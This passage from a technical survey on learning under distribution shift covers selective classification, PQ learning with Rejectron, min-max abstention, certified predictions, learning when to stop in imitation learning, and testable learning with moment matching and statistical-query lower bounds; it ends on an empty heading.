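Real attackers need not keep their changes small. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, cites stickers on traffic signs that fool the vision systems of self-driving cars. The stickers, like the spammers' coloured rectangles, are easy to see and change a few pixels by a lot. Even among small changes, protection against one kind may not extend to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) examined ten CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard for robustness to small changes in each colour value. It reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points, which suggests that the models lose much of their robustness when the attacker can also make changes that are small by other measures of distance.

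Much of this objection applies to the usual benchmarks but not to the theorems, which allow any non-empty perturbation set, such as all pictures made by placing a sticker of limited size anywhere on a sign. Even large changes can be easy to handle. In an example from Montasser and colleagues, inputs have infinitely many features and the attacker can change all but d of them by any amount. If some halfspace is robust to these changes, a learner can ignore every feature the attacker can change and find a good halfspace with a number of examples proportional to d.

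Larger perturbation sets limit what any learner can achieve. If an attacker can turn both a stop sign and a speed-limit sign into the same image, every rule fails on at least one of them. It may also be unclear what U should contain. Montasser points to a way of learning without a description of U, in which the learner repeatedly submits a rule to a program that finds a successful attack whenever one exists. The program must still cover everything a real attacker might do, and no complete list of attacks exists for spam or for hostile prompts to language models. If test inputs can be completely arbitrary, a useful guarantee requires a classifier that may decline to answer.

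## What can be guaranteed when the model may decline to answer?

A selective classifier can keep its errors low even on arbitrary test inputs, provided that the concept class contains the correct rule and the learner sees the unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to answer. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in 2020 for every class of finite VC dimension. However, the classifier may have to decline many test inputs, and sometimes all of them.

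Research on selective classification goes back to work on character recognition in the 1950s. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) describes the two usual measures, coverage (the share of inputs the classifier answers) and selective risk (its error rate on those inputs). Most of the theory assumes test inputs come from the training distribution P. In the late 1980s, some theorists required a classifier to make no errors and reject few inputs, but Goldwasser and colleagues recount that even rectangles take an exponential number of examples to learn under that requirement.

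### Why the learner must see the test inputs

A learner that must choose in advance which inputs to decline will probably still answer some input wrongly, unless it declines everything uncertain. An adversary can then fill the test batch with copies of that input. A learner that sees the batch before choosing can notice the repetition.

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with intervals on a line, where inputs inside an unknown interval have label 1 and all others have label 0. Suppose the training inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and only 4, 5 and 6 have label 1. The interval must begin between 3 and 4 and end between 6 and 7. A learner that declines to answer in those two gaps can label every other input correctly, whatever the test inputs are.

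If all ten training inputs have label 0, the interval cannot contain any of them, so it lies entirely within one gap, which could be between any two neighboring inputs or beyond either end. The learner can choose a number k, decline to answer in every gap that contains more than k test inputs, and answer 0 elsewhere, making at most k errors. Without seeing the test batch, it would have to decline in every gap, because an adversary could place all the test inputs in the gap that contains the interval.

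### PQ learning

In PQ learning, the learner receives n labelled examples from the training distribution P and n unlabelled inputs from the test distribution Q. It returns a rule h and a set S of inputs that it is willing to answer. Two rates measure its performance:

- err_Q is the probability that a random input from Q is in S and h mislabels it.
- rej_P is the probability that a random input from P is outside S.

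A learner PQ-learns a class if, for every P and Q and every correct rule in the class, err_Q + rej_P is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample size and running time must be polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ. err_Q is a share of all test inputs, including those the classifier declines. If the classifier declines 95% of test inputs and misclassifies another 1%, one in five of its answers is wrong.

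The guarantee limits rejections on P, even though the classifier is used on Q, because no useful learner can guarantee few rejections on Q. If every test scan shows an unknown disease, for example, the classifier should reject them all. Limiting rejections on P rules out the trivial solution of rejecting everything, and it also limits rejections on Q when the two distributions are similar.

The usual measure of similarity here is the total variation distance,

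TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

which is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For the population in which two groups make up 90% and 10% of P but 30% and 70% of Q, it is 0.6. The rejection rates satisfy

rej_Q ≤ rej_P + TV(P, Q),

because one can draw an input from Q by drawing one from P and then replacing it with probability TV(P, Q).

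This bound can be very loose. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, a classifier learns which mushrooms are edible from 100 equally common species. The test data contain ten equally common species, nine old and one new. The total variation distance is 0.91, but a classifier that rejects nothing from P can reject at most the new species, or 10% of the test data. Under a tighter inequality, rejected inputs that are at most Λ times as common in Q as in P make up at most Λ × rej_P of Q. In the mushroom example, Λ is 10 for the old species, so if the classifier rejects 0.5% of P, wrongly rejected old species make up at most 5% of Q.

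### How Rejectron works

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, looks for other rules that fit the training data equally well and declines the inputs on which they disagree with its own rule:

1. Use ERM to find a rule h that fits all the training examples.
2. Among the rules that also fit all of them, find the rule c that disagrees with h on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
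3. If c disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch, reject every input on which they disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and answer with h on every input that is left.

Step 2 needs only another run of ERM, on an artificial dataset. This dataset contains n + 1 copies of each training example with its usual label, and one copy of each remaining test input with the opposite of h's label. A rule with few errors on this dataset disagrees with h on many test inputs. ERM won't choose a rule that disagrees with h on a training example, because one such disagreement adds n + 1 errors, more than could be avoided on all n test inputs together. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

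For example, suppose again that the correct cut-off is 0.7, with label 1 below it and label 0 above, and that the training inputs lie between 0 and 0.5. The test inputs now lie between 0 and 1. If ERM returns a cut-off of 0.5, a cut-off of 1 fits the training data equally well but labels half of the test batch differently. Rejectron therefore declines everything above 0.5 and answers the rest. If the correct cut-off were 0.3 instead, every cut-off that fits the training data would be close to 0.3. Rejectron would then answer nearly all inputs, including those far outside the training range, because all of these cut-offs label them 0.

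The limit on errors holds because the correct rule fits the training data and is therefore always a candidate for c. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch, the correct rule would disagree with it on those inputs, and Rejectron would not have stopped. This part of the argument involves no probability.

Rejectron never rejects a training example, because every c agrees with h on all of them. The rejected region depends on at most 1/ε + 1 rules from the class, which limits its complexity. A region that simple would almost certainly contain a training example if it covered much of P, so the rejection rate on P is of order d/(εn), up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the VC dimension. Tolerating fewer errors takes more rounds, which allows a more complicated region and more rejections. The error and rejection rates balance when ε is about √(d/n).

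ERM is computationally hard for many classes. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) builds the set S differently, for classes whose rules can be closely approximated from above and below by polynomials.

### How much data the guarantee takes

With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron achieves err_Q ≤ 2ε* and rej_P ≤ ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

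For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, ε* is about 0.29 with 10,000 examples from each distribution. The theorem's limit on errors is then 57% of Q, which is too high to be useful. With a million examples from each, ε* is about 0.034, so the limits are 6.8% for errors and 3.4% for rejections. Halving these limits takes about four times as much data, compared with about twice as much for halving the error in ordinary realizable learning.

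Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this square root for every class, using rules that label exactly d points 1. For example, with d = 10 and n = 10,000, P is uniform over 80,000 points and Q over the first 894, which include all ten points with label 1. The training sample contains only about an eighth of those 894 points. If the learner declines to answer on the ones it has not seen, it rejects about 1% of P. If it answers 0 on them, it errs on about 1% of Q, and answering 1 is far worse. The unavoidable loss shrinks only in proportion to √(d/n), and extra test inputs do not help, because the bound holds even if the learner already knows Q.

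In this example, the unavoidable loss is about 1%, while the theorem's limits for the same n add up to 86%. The upper and lower bounds on the loss shrink in the same way but differ widely in size.

### An adversary who sees everything

Rejectron also works under free choice, where the adversary picks the whole batch after the learner trains h and before it chooses S. To measure wrongful rejections, the theorem supposes that the adversary starts from n ordinary inputs drawn from P and replaces as many of them as it likes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on the altered batch and the rejection rate on the original inputs are both at most

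√(2d log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n.

This is about 2% for d = 10, n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05. If the adversary replaced 15% of the inputs, the learner would decline at most about 17% of the batch. The adversary may also add training examples if their labels are correct.

The theorem covers only inputs chosen before S is fixed. Rejectron is deterministic, so the adversary can work out what S will be for any batch it might submit, and the theorem allows for this. But a reviewer of the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues objected that a real attacker would also look for new inputs inside S after it is fixed. To cover those inputs, the learner would have to run Rejectron again on each new batch, so it would always answer after the attacker had acted.

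### When no rule is perfect

These results assume that some rule in the class is always right. If the best rule in the class instead errs on up to a fraction η of both P and Q, no amount of data can guarantee that errors and rejections together stay below √(η/8). In ordinary agnostic learning, by contrast, enough data would bring the error close to η.

A small example shows where the square root comes from. Ten unusual inputs each make up 1% of P, and all of them have label 0 in training. One of these labels is wrong, and the learner has no way to identify it. The test distribution Q is spread evenly over the same ten inputs, with correct labels. The correct rule disagrees with 1% of the training data and makes no errors on Q. If the learner answers 0 on all ten inputs, it errs on 10% of Q, and if it declines all ten, it rejects 10% of P. If it declines some and answers 0 on the rest, its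 error rate on Q and its rejection rate on P still add up to 10% on average.

With a suitable setting and enough data, Rejectron keeps errors below about 2√(2η) + 2η and rejections below about 4√(2η). For η = 1%, these bounds are 30% and 57%, so the guarantee is weak unless some rule is almost perfect. The learner must also know η in advance. Klivans and colleagues obtain a similar trade-off by converting a learner that accepts or rejects a whole test set. If the best rule's combined error on P and Q is λ, their error rate is of order λ/r and their rejection rate is of order r, for any chosen r.

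Random labelling mistakes do less damage. If each training label is wrong with some probability below one half, the learner can use a larger sample to find a rule that corrects the labels, then run Rejectron on the corrected data.

### Rejecting without labels

A variant called URejectron chooses S without using any labels. It looks for pairs of rules that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, and it rejects those test inputs. It has the same guarantee against the all-seeing adversary. Because URejectron does not depend on h, it can work alongside a separately trained classifier, including one with more than two categories. But it needs an ERM procedure for pairs of rules, which is harder to provide, and it may reject more than necessary. In the example with a correct cut-off of 0.3, it would decline inputs above 0.5, because without labels it cannot rule out a cut-off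 there.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters. They trained a random forest and a small neural network on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. On new images of the same kind, the forest had an error rate of 3.6% and the network 1.3%. Each test set contained 24,000 such images and 24,000 unusual ones:

- In the natural test, the unusual images were capitals of the same letters.
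- In the adversarial test, they were near-copies of eight images that the classifier got wrong, one for each letter. Each near-copy differed from its original in one pixel, by at most 4 brightness levels out of 256.

The simplified method trained a second model to tell training images from test images, and rejected the images that looked most like test data. In both tests, with a suitable threshold, it rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on the images it answered.

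For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain from training data alone.

| Test images | Rejected by SelectiveNet | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lower-case letters | 21.1% | 0.02% |
| Half capitals | 45.9% | 0.8% |
| Half near-copies of errors | 24.0% | 76.8% |

SelectiveNet handled the capitals well without seeing any test images, so handling a natural shift does not always require seeing the test batch. It failed on the repeated errors, as any method that fixes S in advance can. However, the experiment provides little evidence about Rejectron itself. The same reviewer pointed out that the full algorithms were never run and that thousands of near-copies of eight images are easy to detect. A harder test would use errors that do not resemble one another.

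### Where PQ learning does not apply

PQ learning assumes that the correct labelling rule stays the same, since unlabelled inputs would not reveal a change. The learner also needs a batch of test inputs, which may not exist when a decision is urgent. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that rejections can still be useful afterwards. A website could check the day's images each night and have staff inspect the rejected ones. A hospital might discover a new disease from a cluster of rejected scans.

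Rejections may also fall mainly on one group of people. Commercial systems that infer gender from photographs have been very inaccurate for dark-skinned faces, probably because they were trained mostly on light-skinned ones. A selective classifier might instead reject photographs of people from groups it was not trained on. Rejecting an input can be less harmful than giving a wrong answer, but it can also withhold a correct one. For such cases, Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting more diverse training data or not using machine learning. The reviewer added that a developer who can collect unlabelled photographs of a neglected group could usually label them too.

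### Abstaining at a fixed cost

PQ learning uses separate rates for errors and rejections, but in practice one can often assign a loss to each. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, assign a loss of 1 to an error and a smaller loss α to declining to answer. If a missed diagnosis is ten times as bad as sending a scan to a specialist, α is 0.1. They average these losses over the test batch.

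A learner that declines whenever the rules that fit its training data disagree can be far too cautious. Suppose each rule in the class labels exactly one of a billion inputs 1, and all the training labels are 0. Any unseen input could be the one labeled 1, so the learner would decline nearly everything, even if the training and test distributions P and Q were identical.

Kalai and Kanade's method, min-max abstention, considers how much harm the disagreement could do:

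1. Train h on the labelled examples.
2. For each possible choice of inputs to decline, calculate the worst loss that could result if any one of the fitting rules were correct.
3. Make the choice for which this worst loss is smallest.

In the example, if the test inputs are all different, answering 0 can be wrong on only one of them, so the learner answers. If a single unseen input fills 30% of the batch, answering it could cost 0.3 and declining it costs only 0.3α, so the learner declines. The calculation uses nothing that the learner does not know. ERM can find the worst rule in step 2 by the same trick of reversing labels that Rejectron uses. (The efficient version may decline an input with some probability between 0 and 1.)

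The expected loss is at most

α × TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

The proof compares min-max abstention with a learner that is told which test inputs are unfamiliar. Suppose 10% of Q lies in a region where P has no inputs, and the rest of Q is distributed like P. The informed learner could decline exactly the inputs in that region, for a loss of 0.1α. On the rest, ordinary learning theory ensures that all the rules that fit the training data nearly agree. Min-max abstention minimizes the worst-case loss over all choices of which inputs to decline, including this one, so its worst-case loss can't be higher. With α = 0.2, d = 10 and n = 10,000, the expected loss is at most 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05.

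The table compares the two guarantees for d = 10, with δ = 0.05 for Rejectron. The last column leaves out the term α × TV(P, Q).

| Examples from each distribution | Rejectron: errors on Q | Rejectron: rejections on P | Min-max abstention: additional expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 57% | 29% | 3.0% |
| 100,000 | 20% | 9.9% | 0.36% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.8% | 3.4% | 0.04% |

Min-max abstention avoids the square root partly because its loss is measured only on Q. In the example with 894 test points, P and Q have a total variation distance of almost 0.99, so the bound allows the learner to decline the entire test batch. PQ learning would also penalize the learner for rejecting those points when they occur in P. Kalai and Kanade show that their method can also achieve PQ learning when run on a mixture of inputs from both distributions, but the bound then includes the square root again.

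Total variation can overstate the need to abstain. If P is uniform between 0 and 1 and Q is uniform between 0 and 0.5, their total variation distance is 0.5, but no rule's error on Q is more than twice its error on P. Kalai and Kanade prove a sharper bound, in which α multiplies only the part of Q that exceeds k times P, and k multiplies the learning term. One can choose the k that gives the lowest total. In this example, k = 2 makes the abstention term zero.

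The bound holds on average over batches, but not with high probability for a single batch. If half of Q is a single input that never appears in training, its share of a batch of 10,000 will typically differ from 50% by about half a percentage point. The loss from declining that input varies with its share, and no algorithm can prevent this. If an adversary instead replaces part of the batch, the guarantee does hold with high probability, with the share of replaced inputs in place of the distance.

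Kalai and Kanade extend the approach to linear regression, for which they give a complete polynomial-time algorithm that does not assume an ERM procedure. A regression model might, for example, predict how likely a treatment is to succeed after training on data that contain no high-risk patients.

### Certifying individual answers

A low error rate over a batch does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that answer an input only if they can guarantee the label. In the realizable setting, the best such learner answers exactly where all the rules that fit the training data agree. The correct rule is one of them, so the answer must be right. If two of these rules disagree on an input, either could be correct, so no learner can guarantee the label.

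This approach needs no test batch, and the guarantee for an input does not depend on which distribution it came from. If the training inputs lie between 0 and 0.5 and the correct cut-off is 0.3, the learner can certify the label of an input at 0.9, even if P and Q do not overlap. The number of inputs the learner can answer does depend on Q, and in the example with one exception among a billion inputs, it can answer almost none.

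To measure this, Balcan and colleagues take all the rules that differ from the correct one on at most a share r of P. They then find the probability under Q of the region where at least two of these rules disagree, and divide it by r. The largest value of this ratio over all r > ε is the disagreement coefficient from P to Q, written Θ. With a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² training examples, the learner can certify at least a share 1 − Θε − δ of Q on average.

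Suppose the training inputs are spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and the correct cut-off is 0.5. Cut-offs within r of the correct one can disagree only on inputs between 0.5 − r and 0.5 + r, a stretch of length 2r.

- If Q is also uniform between 0 and 1, Θ is 2. For ε = 1%, the learner can certify about 98% of inputs, apart from δ.
- If Q is uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, more of the test inputs lie near the boundary. Θ is 10, and the guaranteed share falls to about 90%.
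- If the training inputs stop at 0.5, the correct cut-off is 0.7 and Q lies between 0.5 and 1, then rules with no error on P disagree about every test input. The guaranteed share is zero, as it should be.

The same idea gives certificates against small changes to an input. If every rule that fits the training data gives the same label throughout a ball of radius η around the input the learner receives, that label is correct for any original input less than η away. For example, if the closest training inputs on either side of a cut-off are 0.69 and 0.72, a test input at 0.60 has a radius of 0.09. This guarantee is stronger than that of randomized smoothing, which certifies only that the label would stay the same. A classifier that labels every patient healthy would pass a smoothing test everywhere but still be wrong about sick patients.

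For halfspaces, the learner can find the radius by searching for the nearest point where two halfspaces that fit the training data disagree. Balcan and colleagues leave open how to do this efficiently for neural networks. Large networks can fit almost any labels, so a very broad class of networks may contain two that fit the training data but disagree on nearly every new input. In the agnostic setting, the learner can answer where all rules with training error at most ν agree. The answer is right if the correct rule also has training error at most ν, which the learner has to assume.

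### Agents that know when to stop

A robot or a self-driving car makes a series of decisions, and an early mistake can lead it into situations it wasn't trained for. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to imitation learning, in which an agent learns by copying an expert. The agent sees what the expert did in a training environment, but in the test environment it sees only the situations (states) the expert passed through. Dashcam videos from a new city, for instance, show the road but not the steering commands.

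The agent follows its learned policy, a rule that chooses an action in each state, until it decides to stop. It should rarely stop in the training environment. In the test environment, its expected cost until it stops should be at most slightly higher than the expert's over the same period.

One could run Rejectron separately at each step, but the amount of data needed would then grow with the square of the number of steps. For a task with 100 steps, that is a factor of 10,000. Goel and colleagues avoid this factor by noting that an agent which has so far done everything the expert would do is still on the expert's path. It only has to stop before its first deviation. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, works as follows for policies without randomness:

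1. Find the policies that match all of the expert's recorded actions, and choose one to follow.
2. Use the unlabelled test trajectories to select a small committee from the other matching policies.
3. Follow the chosen policy until some committee member would act differently, then stop.

A small committee is enough because of a symmetry. If we draw K + 1 policies independently from the same pool, the last one has at most a 1/(K + 1) chance of disagreeing with the chosen policy strictly before all the others do. The minimax theorem from game theory then gives a way to draw committees that works on average against every matching policy, including the expert's. The committee's size depends on the tolerated failure rate but not on the length of the task. The stopping rate in training and the extra cost at test time, as a share of the maximum cost, both shrink like √(log |Π|/n), where |Π| is the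 number of candidate policies. This rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

If policies choose actions at random, a single disagreement means little, so SeqRejectron adds up the differences between their action probabilities at each step and stops when the total exceeds a limit. This takes more data, in general about 1/ε⁴ labelled demonstrations to reach error ε. The known lower bound for learners that return a policy from the class is about 1/ε³.

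Goel and colleagues tested an approximate version in five simulated environments. In each, the agent learned from 30 demonstrations under normal conditions and then faced harder ones. When the agent stopped, the expert took over. The table shows how much of the performance gap between the agent alone and the expert these handovers closed.

| Environment | Change at test time | Gap closed | Episodes stopped in training environment |
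|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | Motors at 40% of normal torque | 51% | 1.6% |

These scores do not penalize the agent for calling on the expert at test time, so an agent that handed control to the expert at the start of every test episode would close the whole gap. The theory does not rule this out either, since it limits stopping at test time only when the expert's states in the two environments have similar distributions. It also assumes that an expert can take over at any moment without penalty.

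Choosing the committee carefully clearly helped only on the pendulum. There, with stopping in training limited to 5%, SeqRejectron closed 99.8% of the gap and a randomly chosen committee closed 73%. In the other four environments, random committees did about as well. Whether the committee members could disagree in unfamiliar states mattered more. For the walker, committee members trained to disagree with the agent on test trajectories closed 51% of the gap, while ordinary retrained copies of the agent closed only 16%.

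Stopping also helps only if the agent reaches unfamiliar states early enough. When the walker received a single shove at the start, SeqRejectron closed none of the gap, because the later states looked like those in training. In one version of Space Invaders, the expert took over so late that the result was worse than if the agent had never stopped.

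## Can a learner tell when its guarantee no longer holds?

A learner often can, if the training inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution and the concept class is simple enough. The learner runs a test on the unlabelled test inputs before classifying them. If they pass, the classifier's error on the test distribution Q is guaranteed to be low. Otherwise, the learner rejects the whole test set.

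### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, call this model TDS learning. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It either rejects, or accepts and returns a rule h. In the realizable setting, where one rule in the class is correct on both distributions, a TDS learner must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

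- Soundness: if the learner accepts, h errs on at most a share ε of Q.
- Completeness: if Q equals P, the learner accepts.

Soundness rules out a learner that always accepts, and completeness rules out one that avoids mistakes by always rejecting.

A learner may accept a Q that is very different from P. In the earlier example with training inputs between 0 and 0.5, if the correct cut-off is 0.3, the training data determine the label of every input above 0.5, so the learner can accept even if all the test inputs lie there. If the correct cut-off is 0.7, the training data don't determine those labels, and a sound learner has to reject.

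Completeness guarantees nothing when Q differs from P even slightly, so the learner may also reject a harmless shift. A rejection therefore doesn't show that the classifier would have done badly.

Because nobody has labels from Q, a developer cannot check a classifier on held-out labelled examples the way they could in ordinary learning. Efficient TDS learners make up for this by assuming that P has a particular form, such as a standard Gaussian, while assuming nothing about the inputs from Q.

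### Why not compute the discrepancy?

In principle, a learner could estimate the discrepancy between P and Q and accept if it is small. But Klivans and colleagues report that every known algorithm for computing the discrepancy takes exponential time, even for halfspaces and decision trees.

*Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) gives the first proof that computing discrepancy is hard in general. The lower bounds on TDS learning described below also limit discrepancy testing for halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs. Combining an efficient discrepancy test with an ordinary halfspace learner would give an efficient TDS learner, which those bounds rule out when the required error is very small. This argument needs no unproven conjecture such as P ≠ NP, but it covers only algorithms that examine Q through statistical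 queries.

### Matching moments

A moment is the average of a product of coordinates, such as x₁, x₁² or x₁²x₂. Its degree is the number of factors, so these three have degrees 1, 2 and 3. Klivans and colleagues replace the discrepancy with a comparison of moments:

1. Calculate all the moments of the test inputs up to some fixed degree.
2. Reject if any of them is not close to the same moment of P.
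3. Otherwise accept, and classify with the low-degree polynomial that best fits the training labels.

With 100 coordinates, there are about 4.6 million moments of degree 4 or less, which is a lot of averages but a feasible calculation.

Suppose the training inputs are standard Gaussian and the labels are given by a halfspace far from the centre, so that an input has label 1 exactly when it lies more than 5 units from the origin in some direction v. About one training input in 3.5 million has label 1, so the learner will probably see only 0s and learn nothing about v. Always answering 0 is almost perfect on the training distribution P, but it is wrong on 10% of test inputs if the test distribution Q places that many beyond the boundary.

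The learner can check that few inputs from Q lie beyond the boundary without knowing v. Let z be an input's position along v, with the boundary at z = 5. Since (z/5)⁴ is at least 1 beyond the boundary and never negative elsewhere, its average is at least the share of inputs beyond the boundary. For a standard Gaussian, z⁴ averages 3, so that share is at most 3/625, or about 0.5%. Because z is a weighted sum of the coordinates, z⁴ is a weighted sum of products of four coordinates. The averages of these products are the degree-4 moments, and if all of Q's match the Gaussian's closely enough, z⁴ averages about 3 in every direction. If 10% of Q were beyond the boundary, z⁴ would average at least 62.5 and the learner would reject.

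Higher degrees give stronger certificates. Degree 8 lowers the limit from 0.5% to 0.03%. A degree proportional to log(1/ε) is enough to certify an error of ε this way.

### Sandwiching polynomials

The same idea works for any class in which each rule f has sandwiching polynomials, meaning two low-degree polynomials that satisfy p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) at every input x and differ only slightly on average over P. In the example, 0 and (z/5)⁴ sandwich the halfspace.

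The sandwich must hold everywhere, including where P has almost no inputs. A polynomial that is close to f only on average over P could be far from f in such a region, and all of Q's inputs might fall there.

Let b be the average of (p_up − p_down)² on P, and let p be the polynomial fitted to the training labels. Ignoring sampling error, matching moments transfers a low error from P to Q as follows:

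1. At every input, f is within p_up − p_down of p_down. So (p − f)² ≤ 2(p − p_down)² + 2(p_up − p_down)², whatever distribution the input came from.
2. The right-hand side is a polynomial, so its average is a weighted sum of moments. If the moments match, it has nearly the same average on Q as on P.
3. On P, that average is at most 10b. This is because p fits the labels at least as well as p_down does, so (p − f)² averages at most b and (p − p_down)² at most 4b.
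4. The classifier answers 1 where p is at least ½ and 0 elsewhere. Each mistake therefore requires (p − f)² to be at least ¼, so the error on Q is at most about 40b.

If b is 0.02%, for example, the classifier errs on at most about 0.8% of Q. The squares in this argument are essential because the square of a polynomial is a polynomial, but its absolute value is not.

### A faster test for halfspaces

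A polynomial needs a high degree to approximate the sharp boundary of a halfspace that passes close to the centre of the data, so handling these halfspaces with polynomials alone takes a lot of computation. For such halfspaces, Klivans and colleagues use the training labels to locate the boundary very precisely, then count the test inputs that fall too close to it.

For example, suppose the correct classifier is a halfspace through the origin in 100 dimensions and the training inputs are Gaussian, so they lie about 10 units from the origin. If the learner knows the halfspace's direction to within 0.1 degrees, the label of such an input is uncertain only within about 0.017 units of the estimated boundary. That strip contains 1.4% of the training inputs. The learner can accept if few test inputs fall in the strip, and it rejects if test inputs are concentrated there.

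This method fails for the halfspace at a distance of 5 because the learner cannot locate the boundary. The full algorithm therefore combines the two approaches. If a large training sample contains both labels, the algorithm locates the boundary and counts test inputs near it. If nearly all the labels are the same, the algorithm predicts that label and uses moments to check that Q has few inputs far from the centre.

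### Testing only what matters to the trained rule

Discrepancy compares every pair of rules, but a learner that has already chosen h needs to compare only h with the rules that might be correct. Chandrasekaran and colleagues define the localized discrepancy as the largest value of Q(h ≠ f) − P(h ≠ f) over a chosen set of such rules f. If f is the correct rule, the difference is the error of h on Q minus its error on P.

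Their test for classes with sandwiching polynomials compares the Chow parameters of h, which are the averages of h(x) times a product of coordinates. The reason is that h and f disagree when one gives 1 and the other 0, so

Q(h ≠ f) = average of h(1 − f) + (1 − h)f ≤ average of h(1 − p_down) + (1 − h)p_up.

The last expression depends only on moments and Chow parameters. If these match, it has the same average on P, where it is only slightly above P(h ≠ f). The expression contains no squares, so the plain gap p_up − p_down only needs to be small on average. For some classes, including circuits with a fixed number of layers, the best known polynomials with a small plain gap have a far lower degree than those with a small squared gap, so the running time improves exponentially.

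Chandrasekaran and colleagues give an even simpler test for intersections of halfspaces, which label an input 1 only if it is on the right side of every boundary. The test checks that few test inputs lie near the boundary of h and that the inputs are not too spread out in any direction. It accepts a wide family of distributions, including some with several clusters or heavy tails, so it avoids many of the needless rejections that completeness permits. It also runs in polynomial time after training, although training may take exponentially longer. A hospital with modest computers could therefore, in principle, run the test on its own patients' data before using a model trained elsewhere.

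### How long it takes

In the table, d is the number of coordinates of an input (not the VC dimension), and the exponents omit constant and logarithmic factors. An intersection is balanced if each label makes up at least a fraction ε of the training data. "Perfect" labels come from a rule in the class.

| What the learner learns | Training inputs | Labels | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspace through the origin | Gaussian and similar | Imperfect | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
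| Any halfspace | Gaussian | Perfect | d^(log(1/ε)) |
| Any halfspace | Gaussian or random bits | Imperfect | d^(1/ε²) |
| Balanced intersection of k halfspaces through the origin | Gaussian | Perfect | (dk/ε)^k + d(k/ε)^(k²) |
| Balanced intersection of any k halfspaces | Gaussian | Perfect | Polynomial in d, exponential in 1/ε and a power of k |
| Network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units | Bounded | Imperfect | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
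| Single ReLU unit | Bounded | Imperfect | Polynomial in d, times 2^(1/ε) |
| Sigmoid network with t layers | Bounded | Imperfect | Polynomial in d, times 2^((log(1/ε))^(t−1)) |

These differences are huge. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, d^(log(1/ε)) is about 40,000 and d^(1/ε²) is 10^200, before any omitted constants.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for networks. These networks predict numbers, and their error is the square root of the average squared difference from the correct number. The learner builds a set of features from both training and test inputs, then checks on fresh samples that every weighted sum of these features has nearly the same average square on P and Q. Classifiers need a training distribution that doesn't put too many inputs near a boundary, where a small movement can flip the label, but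 these networks don't need this condition because their outputs change gradually.

The theorem's one assumption about Q is that the correct numbers there are not too extreme. Otherwise, a rare but enormous value could dominate the squared error, and the learner could not detect it from unlabelled inputs.

Some classes are much harder to learn with a test for shift than without one. Klivans and colleagues prove that TDS learning of convex sets with Gaussian training inputs takes time exponential in the input dimension d. Ordinary learning takes time exponential in about √d.

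### Statistical query lower bounds

A statistical query algorithm has access only to approximate averages over the input distribution, not to individual inputs. For each query, it chooses a function q with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of q to within a tolerance φ. It can use the answers to choose further queries. Estimating one such average from samples takes about 1/φ² inputs, so a tiny tolerance corresponds to a huge sample. The model covers most common techniques, including gradient descent and moment matching, but it excludes some algorithms, such as Gaussian elimination, which learns parity functions (whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd) far faster than any statistical query algorithm can.

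Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift*, prove that d^(log(1/ε)) is essentially the best possible running time for a single halfspace in this model. The argument turns a TDS learner into a detector for a hidden direction:

1. Give the learner Gaussian training inputs that all have label 0. These are consistent with a distant halfspace in any direction.
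2. If the test inputs are Gaussian too, the learner must accept, and its rule must answer 0 almost everywhere.
3. Suppose instead that Q is Gaussian except along one hidden direction, where a share 10ε of its inputs lies beyond the distant boundary. The learner must either reject or answer 1 on most of those inputs.
4. One more query, about how often the rule answers 1, therefore reveals which case holds.

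The hidden distribution can match the low-degree moments of a Gaussian exactly. Earlier work showed that finding the direction in which such a distribution is hidden takes either an extremely precise query or exponentially many queries.

This lower bound applies when d is at most about ε^(−1/4) and the training sample is not too large. For 100 coordinates, the error must be about one in 100 million or less, so the theorem does not show that certifying an error of 1% is infeasible. The sample size must be limited because a learner with exponentially more examples could locate even a distant boundary.

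If both labels are reasonably common in the training data, the difficulty disappears for one halfspace but not for an intersection of two. One boundary can pass through the middle of the data and balance the labels while the other is too far away to affect them. Two halfspaces through the origin cause a different problem when they point in almost opposite directions. Their intersection is then a thin wedge with almost no training inputs, although Q may place many inputs there. Requiring balanced labels rules out this case and makes polynomial running time possible for any fixed number of halfspaces through the origin.

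### Tolerating small shifts

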